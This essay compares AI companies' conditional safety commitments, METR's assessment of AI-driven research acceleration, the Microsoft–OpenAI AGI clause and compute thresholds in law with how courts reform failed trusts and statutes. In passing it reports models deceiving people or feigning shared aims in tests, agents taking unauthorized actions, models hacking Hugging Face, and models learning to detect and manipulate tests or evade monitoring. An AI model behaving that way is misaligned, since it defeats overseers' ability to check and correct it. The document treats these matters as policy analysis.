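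The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, uses deadlines instead of triggers. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

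Common dates ease the collective action problem, because each company can act without finding out what the others are doing. They also make it easy to judge whether a company has kept its commitment. In January, anyone can ask Meta for the name of its auditor. But a company could meet both deadlines and still release a model that its auditor thought was dangerous, because hiring an auditor doesn't commit the company to following the auditor's advice. Chinese developers are not among the six, so the worry about outside competitors remains.

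### Promises that came due

The clearest case of Anthropic keeping a conditional commitment once it was triggered came on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security for the model's weights. The trigger left a margin for uncertainty, as Karnofsky had intended.

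There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to choose between its promise and its release date. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but changing a standard the week before it applies makes it harder to tell how much the original promise constrained the company.

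When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It kept this smaller promise in February 2026 by publishing a report for Opus 4.6, according to its record of policy updates. Anthropic has also met some goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system in October 2026 for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

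In the same record of policy updates, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had fallen short of its first policy in four ways. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the promised safety margin. The company had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text. It judged that none of this had created much risk, then doubled the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed margin. Those changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic had assessed its own compliance and then relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet.

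Companies have also paused work after something went wrong. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and testing around the start of September. OpenAI had paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level, so its August pause may be the closest example so far of an if-then pause.

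Systematic counts of how many promises AI companies keep are rare. The best known, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on promises made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. The scores depended on public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly. Most of the promises were unconditional, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for if-then commitments. Such a count would have to separate promises that companies kept from those whose trigger had not occurred, and record any that a company changed before its trigger occurred.

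### Triggers that nobody wrote down

A more radical proposal is for companies to honour the if-then commitments they would have written several years ago. If a developer in 2020 had listed the events that ought to stop AI development, the list might well have included a model deceiving people or pretending to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen models do both in tests. On this argument, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards this behaviour requires, and then put those safeguards in place.

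The argument addresses a weakness in promises that companies can revise. As models gradually improve, people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a company can move each threshold just before reaching it. Imagining a promise made earlier is a check on this.

But nobody can establish what a company would have written in 2020. Critics would choose strict triggers and companies would choose lenient ones, whereas the judges in *Edgerly* at least had Barker's will. Early fears can also turn out to be exaggerated, and a company that had to act on all of them would have to act on the mistaken ones too. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not justify stricter safeguards, and it treated that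 level as a signal for further testing instead.

It is more practical to hold companies to triggers they did write. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for stronger security than ASL-3 once models could dramatically accelerate AI research. The current threshold is defined differently, so the company's announcement in November 2026 does not prove that it had reached the old one. But Anthropic could publish an assessment of whether it had, and whether its security would have met the old standard. If it had reached the old threshold without that security, the earlier policy would have required a pause until the security was ready, whereas the delay it chose was for at least six weeks.

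## Who decides whether the condition has been met

In T's fund, A's death starts the last twenty-one years of the wait, and a death certificate proves it. The registrar who signs the certificate gains nothing by choosing a different date. Families sometimes dispute who a child's parents are, but courts have long had rules for that. There is no such record of an AI model's capabilities. Somebody has to define the capability, test for it and announce the result, and so far that has usually been a company with a lot to gain or lose from the answer.

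### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

Under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from Microsoft's investment in July 2019 to April 2026, when the clause ended.

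At first the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which gives no way to measure whether systems outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI could keep its most valuable technology for itself by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none.

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Press reports in 2025 added that OpenAI's board would also decide whether this financial test had been met, but that Microsoft had to agree and could not object unreasonably. The test protected Microsoft, which could lose its rights only once the technology looked capable of repaying it.

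The test depended on how much the systems were able to earn. That is a forecast, so two honest accountants could disagree about it, even though a sum of money seems easier to verify than general intelligence. The test also had little to do with the charter. A popular advertising product might pass, and a system that outperformed most workers might fail because competitors had driven prices down.

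OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again on 28 October 2025. Under the terms in their joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone, as TechRadar pointed out. The answer also mattered much less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

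OpenAI still had reasons to want a finding of AGI, which would end Microsoft's access to those methods, its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft still preferred delay, but it had less to lose from such a finding. It also held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and had gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

The panel could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what evidence the experts would see or how long they would have. The 2030 limit made these gaps tolerable for the research rights, since a deadlocked panel could prolong Microsoft's access by only a few years. The revenue share had no such limit, so payments would continue until the panel verified AGI.

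In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they replaced both with fixed terms, so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived for the purposes of this contract. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Microsoft gained income that a declaration of AGI could not cut off, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI gained a cap on its total payments and the freedom to license its technology to others.

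The two companies could replace the event with dates because they were mainly dividing money, and each had something to trade. A safety promise is harder to convert to dates because a safeguard that starts on 1 January 2030 may come years after the dangerous model. The public, which the safeguard protects, also takes no part when the company renegotiates.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

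Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decides whether AI has automated enough of its research to cross the threshold described earlier. The policy has no counterparty with Microsoft's bargaining power. Either a "dramatic acceleration" in progress or a model that could replace the whole research staff would cross the threshold, and the acceleration will probably come first.

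Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is at least as fast as the best pace Anthropic sustained over three or more generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

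In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one, so the gain has to be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

That test is harder to meet than it sounds. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which means three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so extra labour alone achieves less. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten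 days of work every day.

Anthropic reworded this test in April 2026, five weeks after the rewritten policy took effect, and again in July. It described the April revision (version 3.1) as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the threshold better reflect what it had intended.

The July revision, version 3.4, addressed a harder case. Suppose research without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI tools restore it to the full pace. AI has doubled the pace research would otherwise have had, but a graph of progress shows no change. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue as before. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which the company admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

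The reasoning makes sense, but it lets AI take over much of the research without Anthropic crossing its own threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a finding it was about to make. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. If that was right, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under the broader reading either.

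The incentive is still bad. Anthropic has to send any heavily redacted risk report on a model to an outside reviewer only after Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. That conclusion may also require it to delay development, depending on its competitors. A company that wanted to avoid these obligations could ask for more data, choose a faster baseline or revise the definition.

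In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had met the threshold. Cotra notes that the company had written in its prospectus only days earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company selling shares has reasons to be forthcoming, since fast progress attracts investors and the law punishes firms that mislead them. But the announcement did not force Anthropic to stop work, so it does not show how the company would rule if a finding would seriously hurt its business.

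### What METR could and could not establish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside examination of the question so far, came between those two statements to investors. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

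METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main estimate, from an Anthropic index that combines many tests, was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

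METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

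Readers cannot check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions were an acceptable tradeoff for getting the report but wants Congress to see the full version.

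Full publication would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. In METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

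The choice of baseline matters as much as the evidence. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it consists almost entirely of the faster years. Compared with earlier years, progress would already have looked doubled in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. Anthropic's rule avoids that false alarm by using the fastest sustained pace from before AI's contribution became "significant". But someone has to decide when that happened, and choosing a later date can put AI-assisted progress into the baseline and make the condition harder to meet.

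### A limit based on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that looks easier to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests comparing models by their pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of one half. If the probability is one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Averaging the loss over a large sample gives a single score for the model, and a lower score is better.

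According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.7.

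Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The proposal is for "common limits" based on perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

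Loss has a clear advantage over the computing-power thresholds in state and EU law because it also falls when developers find better algorithms. A very efficient model could stay under California's threshold and still reach a limit on loss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a better basis for pacing than computing power alone.

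Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. One was that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of its training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report.

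Developers could also make the number look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

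Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honest companies would need to agree on a unit for measuring loss. Suppose two models predict the word "unbelievable" equally well, but the first treats it as one token and the second splits it into three. Their total loss on the word is the same, but the second model's average loss per token is a third of the first's. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

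A limit would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. At constant loss, capabilities rose about half as fast as they did among the best of these models, so a limit might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models. Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its flaws, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki did not name a judge. Whoever fills that role would also have to decide whether monitoring had improved enough to lift the limit.

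Kaplan would keep loss and add three measurements: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover what loss misses, but they bring back the difficulties METR had. According to Anthropic's policy, models may also become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes checking how companies use their computing power instead of testing their models. Each company would publish how it divides that power, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would check the records. In the paper's example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share spent on making its models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. Someone must still classify each project, but a record of what a company's chips did depends less on judgment than an estimate of what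 its model can do. The proposal's weakness is that even a small share of a large and growing supply of chips may be enough to build a dangerous model.

### Comparing the possible judges

| Judge | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that made the promise | Complete | Poor, because it bears the cost of a finding | Fast, if it wants to decide |
| An expert panel | Whatever the contract grants | Good, if neither side controls the appointments | Slow if the experts meet only when a dispute arises |
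| An outside evaluator | Can be extensive, but on the company's terms | Better, though it needs the company's cooperation next time | Weeks or months |
| A regulator | Can be compulsory | Independent of the company but open to political pressure | Often slow, unless the law sets a deadline |

An outside evaluator's access can vary greatly even at one company. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, but METR was mainly assessing the company's argument. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR gathered much stronger evidence during eleven weeks inside the company, but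 Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from public view.

Anthropic's policy now sets better terms for the reviews it requires. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company freely but must protect its confidential information.

Speed is a harder problem. METR's assessment took more than 70 days, compared with Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for a law would allow almost enough time. With a shorter wait, the evaluator needs to be in place, with its access agreed, before the company finishes the model.

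Only a regulator could readily compel several rivals to provide evidence. That matters for promises that depend on what competitors do, because METR cannot establish from its work at Anthropic how careful OpenAI or xAI is being. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged their safety arguments. It would be sensible for the company to supply the data, a standing evaluator to take the measurements, and a regulator or panel to make the ruling.

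### What a usable trigger must specify

The drafters of a trigger should first specify what the judge will measure, in what unit and against which baseline. They should then name the judge, guarantee the judge access to the evidence, and let someone other than the company ask for a ruling. OpenAI's AGI process makes the mistake of letting only OpenAI start it. Measures also go out of date, so the clause needs a procedure for replacing them. If the company proposes a new measure, the old one should apply until the judge approves the change.

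The clause also needs a date for the ruling and a standard of proof, which can change the outcome. Suppose a company promised stronger safeguards once progress had doubled, and the evaluator reported METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The safeguards would not be required if the standard were a best estimate of at least 2, but they would be if the company had to show that progress had not doubled, because the interval extends above 2.

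When the danger is serious, the company should have to show that it is still below the threshold. A judge who could not reach a conclusion by the deadline would treat the threshold as crossed until the next measurement. This would sometimes impose safeguards too early, and the company would pay for them. But the company holds most of the missing evidence, and this rule would give it a reason to share that evidence.

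## Why regulators cannot rely on court-ordered reform

A trigger can fail even if it has a good judge, a clear unit and a fixed deadline. For example, an evaluator might report in 2028 that models well below a law's threshold are now as dangerous as those above it. If a family trust failed, section 3 of the Uniform Act would require a court to reform it. No court has that duty for an AI law, a treaty or a company policy, and most of the conditions that let judges reform trusts are missing in those cases.

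### Testing the conditions for reform

A judge can often work out what an AI law is for. SB 53, for example, requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year so that "frontier model" covers "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The purpose is clear, but no one can work out from it what the compute threshold should be.

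A judge who knew exactly what the legislators wanted might still not know whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations set in October 2023 would have had to fall to about 2 × 10^25 by October 2026 to keep covering equally capable models. If efficiency had tripled each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the threshold would have had to fall to about 4 × 10^24. But Epoch AI concluded from its forecasts that regulators would have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The *Edgerly* judges did not have this problem, because the common law supplied the age of 21.

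The legislators also struck a bargain when they narrowed SB 53 to get it passed. A court that lowered the threshold would change the terms of that bargain, whereas Barker had bargained with nobody over his will. Treaty parties may not even share a purpose. The nuclear powers joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, while many other parties also wanted disarmament.

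Reform also requires a court with power over the result. A probate court can order T's trustee to pay A's child at 21. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. In the Danube case, it sent the two states back to negotiate. Most voluntary company policies never come before a court.

SB 53 partly changes this for company policies, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A court could fine the developer for ignoring the current version, but it could not restore a stricter version that the developer had replaced.

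A court can also act only if someone brings a case, and lawsuits are more likely to loosen an AI rule than to tighten it. A company that thinks a rule is too strict usually has grounds to sue because the rule costs it money, while a Californian who thinks SB 53's threshold is too high has none. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's safety duties, although employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

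An outdated threshold has no fixed date, such as a ninetieth anniversary, on which everyone must accept that it has failed. Unlike Barker, its makers can still change it, which gives a court a good reason to leave it alone.

### When an agency changed the number itself

American regulators have already tried to repair an unworkable threshold without going back to the legislature. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build a factory or power plant that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", depending on the industry. A separate operating permit has a 100-ton threshold.

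Those numbers made sense for soot or sulphur dioxide, since only a big plant emits that much. A 1977 Senate report gave new steel mills as an example of what the construction permits were for. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, said the permits would not cover farms, hospitals, schools or grocery stores.

In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act's general definition. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gas emissions from cars, and concluded that the Act's permit requirements for buildings and factories now covered these gases too. But burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than other pollutants, so even a modest boiler can emit 250 tons a year, enough to require a permit. The EPA estimated that the number of sites needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1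 million.

For greenhouse gases, the EPA replaced the thresholds of 100 and 250 tons with 75,000 and 100,000 tons, depending on the permit and on whether the plant was new. This was close to what a court does when it reforms a trust. The agency kept the programme, changed only the part that had stopped working, and brought its coverage back to the large industrial plants that Congress had in mind.

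In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the EPA's change by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the agency could not rewrite clear statutory numbers to make the law work better. The majority instead held that greenhouse gases alone could not make a plant subject to the permit requirements.

The EPA still got most of what it wanted. Seven justices agreed that the agency could require a plant to control greenhouse gases if the plant already needed a construction permit because of its other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 per cent of the greenhouse gases from American factories, power plants and other fixed sources. The EPA's rewritten thresholds would have added only about another 3 per cent. The programme survived largely because the Act still required permits on the basis of other pollutants.

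Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters on the thresholds, argued for something very close to cy-près reform. He pointed out that the majority was already reading an unwritten exception into the Act by taking "any air pollutant" to exclude greenhouse gases. He would have applied the exception to "any source" instead, excluding small emitters and keeping large ones. Breyer borrowed his method from an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who asked "how we think persons, actuated by such a purpose, would have dealt with it".

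Breyer's reading served the purpose of the threshold better, but even if it had won, it would not have helped with California's problem. His exception would have removed small sources from a law that covered too many, whereas SB 53 may cover too few models. Nobody can read "greater than 10^26" to include a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A court that added such models would also expose their developers to fines under a rule the legislature never passed.

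*Utility Air* binds federal agencies, but California's courts apply much the same principle and have held since at least the 1960s that a state agency cannot enlarge a statute by regulation. If the Department of Technology concluded that the threshold should be 10^25, it could only recommend the change.

### How far judges will go themselves

Judges sometimes save part of a defective statute. A 2003 New Hampshire law required doctors to notify a parent 48 hours before performing an abortion on a minor. It had no exception for emergencies that threatened the patient's health but not her life, so the lower courts struck down the whole law. In *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously told the lower courts to reconsider. They could block enforcement in those emergencies alone, instead of striking down the whole law, provided the legislature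 would have preferred a narrower law to none at all.

The *Edgerly* judges had asked a similar question about Barker. In *Ayotte*, however, the justices set limits that would rule out most repairs to an AI threshold. They said judges should not rewrite a state's law even while trying to save it, and should be especially careful "where line-drawing is inherently complex". They also worried that legislators might pass a law that was too broad and leave the courts to decide whom it covered. Choosing a new compute threshold would be highly complex line-drawing, because a judge would have to estimate how quickly algorithms are improving.

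A more basic obstacle is that courts consider such repairs only after finding a law unconstitutional. A threshold that has become a poor guide to danger violates nobody's constitutional rights, so a court would never reach the question of how to repair it. (The Supreme Court has since overruled the abortion precedents behind *Ayotte*, but not *Ayotte*'s approach to partly invalid laws.)

California's judges have claimed a somewhat wider power. In *Kopp v. Fair Political Practices Commission* (1995), the state's supreme court said it could rewrite an unconstitutional law if it could stay close to the policy the lawmakers had clearly expressed. It declined to rewrite the law in that case, which limited campaign contributions. This power is probably the closest American judges have come to cy-près reform of a statute, and it too applies only to constitutional defects.

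An agency might instead hope to update a law by reinterpreting its vaguer terms. For forty years, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's experience.

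The end of *Chevron* deference makes little difference to numerical thresholds, since the EPA lost *Utility Air* while *Chevron* was still in force. It matters more for terms such as "high-impact capabilities" or "adequate safeguards". If Congress used such a term in a federal AI law without saying who should define it, an agency could no longer expect the courts to accept a new definition each time the technology changed.

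Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a statutory term. The justices cited a law that makes companies report dangerous defects in nuclear facilities and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define how serious the danger must be. An AI law could likewise leave an agency to define "frontier model." The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains that such delegations never depended on *Chevron*, though Congress must supply an intelligible principle.

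### Who can change the text

Because courts will rarely help, the repair usually has to come from whoever made the commitment.

| Text | Who can repair it | What they need | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A majority and usually the executive's signature | The old wording stays in force |
| Treaty | The parties | Usually the consent of each state that the change will bind | The old terms continue or expire |
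| Company policy | The company | Its own approval | The current promise stands until the company changes it |

Legislators want to protect the public, but they also hear from companies that would have to pay for stricter rules. Sometimes companies ask for the rules to be fixed, as OpenAI did, according to Constantin, after its models hacked Hugging Face. It is encouraging that OpenAI asked, but waiting for an incident of that size is a poor substitute for updating the rules routinely.

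A state that benefits from a weak treaty can usually refuse to be bound by a stronger version. This is a serious problem for AI because the one country that refuses a lower cap on computing power may be the one the others most need to restrain.

Anthropic and its competitors can act fastest because they need nobody else's vote to amend their policies. But a company often gains from a weaker promise. Barker's son had a similar conflict of interest, since he stood to inherit if the gift to the grandchildren failed. No court would have let him write the reformed version, even though he might have been fair. A company may also have good reasons to change a promise, such as a safeguard that doesn't work. Outsiders can distinguish those reasons from commercial ones only if they can see the evidence.

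### What is left after a failure

When T's gift fails, somebody still owns the money. A's children lose out if it goes to T's heirs instead, as it may, but the fund is intact and the trustee continues to look after it. If a court later finds a mistake, it can often order the recipients to return the money.

A failed safety clause may leave no constraint at all. If a cap on training expires before the parties agree on the next step, developers can resume training at any scale. If a capable model falls below California's threshold, its developer does not have to publish a report when releasing it. Lawsuits over injuries and criminal charges may still offer some protection, but mostly after somebody has been hurt, and a safety clause is meant to prevent the injury.

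A correction may also come too late to matter. A developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them or thieves have stolen them. A stricter rule next year would not undo a cyberattack or a biological weapon that the model had already made possible.

International agreements could suffer a less obvious loss of this kind. backslashN describes a proposal under which developers would publish advances in algorithms, because governments would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that smaller clusters may soon be enough. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they could not make the published algorithms secret again.

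Strict rules can also cause irreversible harm. If a needless pause delayed a useful medicine by a year, some patients would die before it arrived. The comparison therefore depends on how likely, how large and how reversible each kind of harm is.

### A model of when waiting pays

A simple model shows how much the case for waiting depends on reform. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Imagine that someone has to decide at signing whether to strike a doubtful clause or keep it and wait. Striking it is worth zero. The value of waiting is:

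pB − u − (1 − p)(1 − s)L

Here p is the chance that the clause proves sound, B is the benefit if it does, and u is the burden of living with the uncertainty. If the clause fails, the loss is L, and reform recovers a share s of it. The last term is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss that reform cannot recover.

Waiting breaks even when the whole expression equals zero. Solving for p gives:

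p = (u + (1 − s)L) / (B + (1 − s)L)

With B = 10, u = 1 and L = 20, if reform recovers 90 per cent of the loss, as it might for a trust whose money is still in the bank, the unrecovered loss is 2 and the break-even chance is 3/12, or 0.25. If reform recovers only 10 per cent, the unrecovered loss is 18 and the break-even chance is 19/28, or about 0.68.

A clause with a 60 per cent chance of proving sound would therefore be worth keeping in the first case, where its value is 4.2, and worth striking in the second, where its value is −2.2. The two cases differ only in how well someone can repair the harm the clause causes.

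The table shows the break-even chance for a larger loss as well.

| Share of the loss that reform recovers | Break-even p if L = 20 | Break-even p if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 50 per cent | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 10 per cent | 0.68 | 0.91 |

Even very good reform may not be enough when the potential harm is catastrophic. Recovering 90 per cent of a loss of 100 leaves 10 unrecovered, the same amount as recovering half of a loss of 20 would leave.

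The most important assumption is that striking the clause is worth zero. This is reasonable if the drafters would replace a doubtful conditional duty with a plain one that starts at once. B and L then measure how much better or worse the conditional clause turns out to be than the plain duty. But if the alternative is no rule at all, striking the clause also does harm. If that harm is 5, L is 20 and only 10 per cent of L is recoverable, the break-even chance falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Critics of a weak safety clause should therefore ask what would replace it before trying to remove it.

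The model also leaves out what people learn while they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by making companies disclose evidence that the government can check. Such evidence is a benefit of waiting if somebody can use it to change the rule. Nobody knows p for an AI clause either, because most AI clauses have not yet reached their first review, whereas lawyers had centuries of family trusts to learn from.

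### Granting the power to amend in advance

Deciding at the start who may repair the clause is one way to recover more of the loss, and the EU did this for its compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the Commission can amend the threshold itself, and that the AI Act expressly mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission knows what the threshold is meant to track.

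The Commission has much of what a court would lack, including a stated purpose, a legal power and staff who can study the evidence. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extendable by another three, so the elected institutions keep some control. The EPA had no comparable power to change the numbers in the Clean Air Act.

However, the Commission has no deadline to act, and companies that prefer the existing threshold can lobby it to wait. A future Commission could also use the power to raise the threshold too far. EU law allows the legislature to delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission could not, for example, use this power to create a new set of duties for developers.

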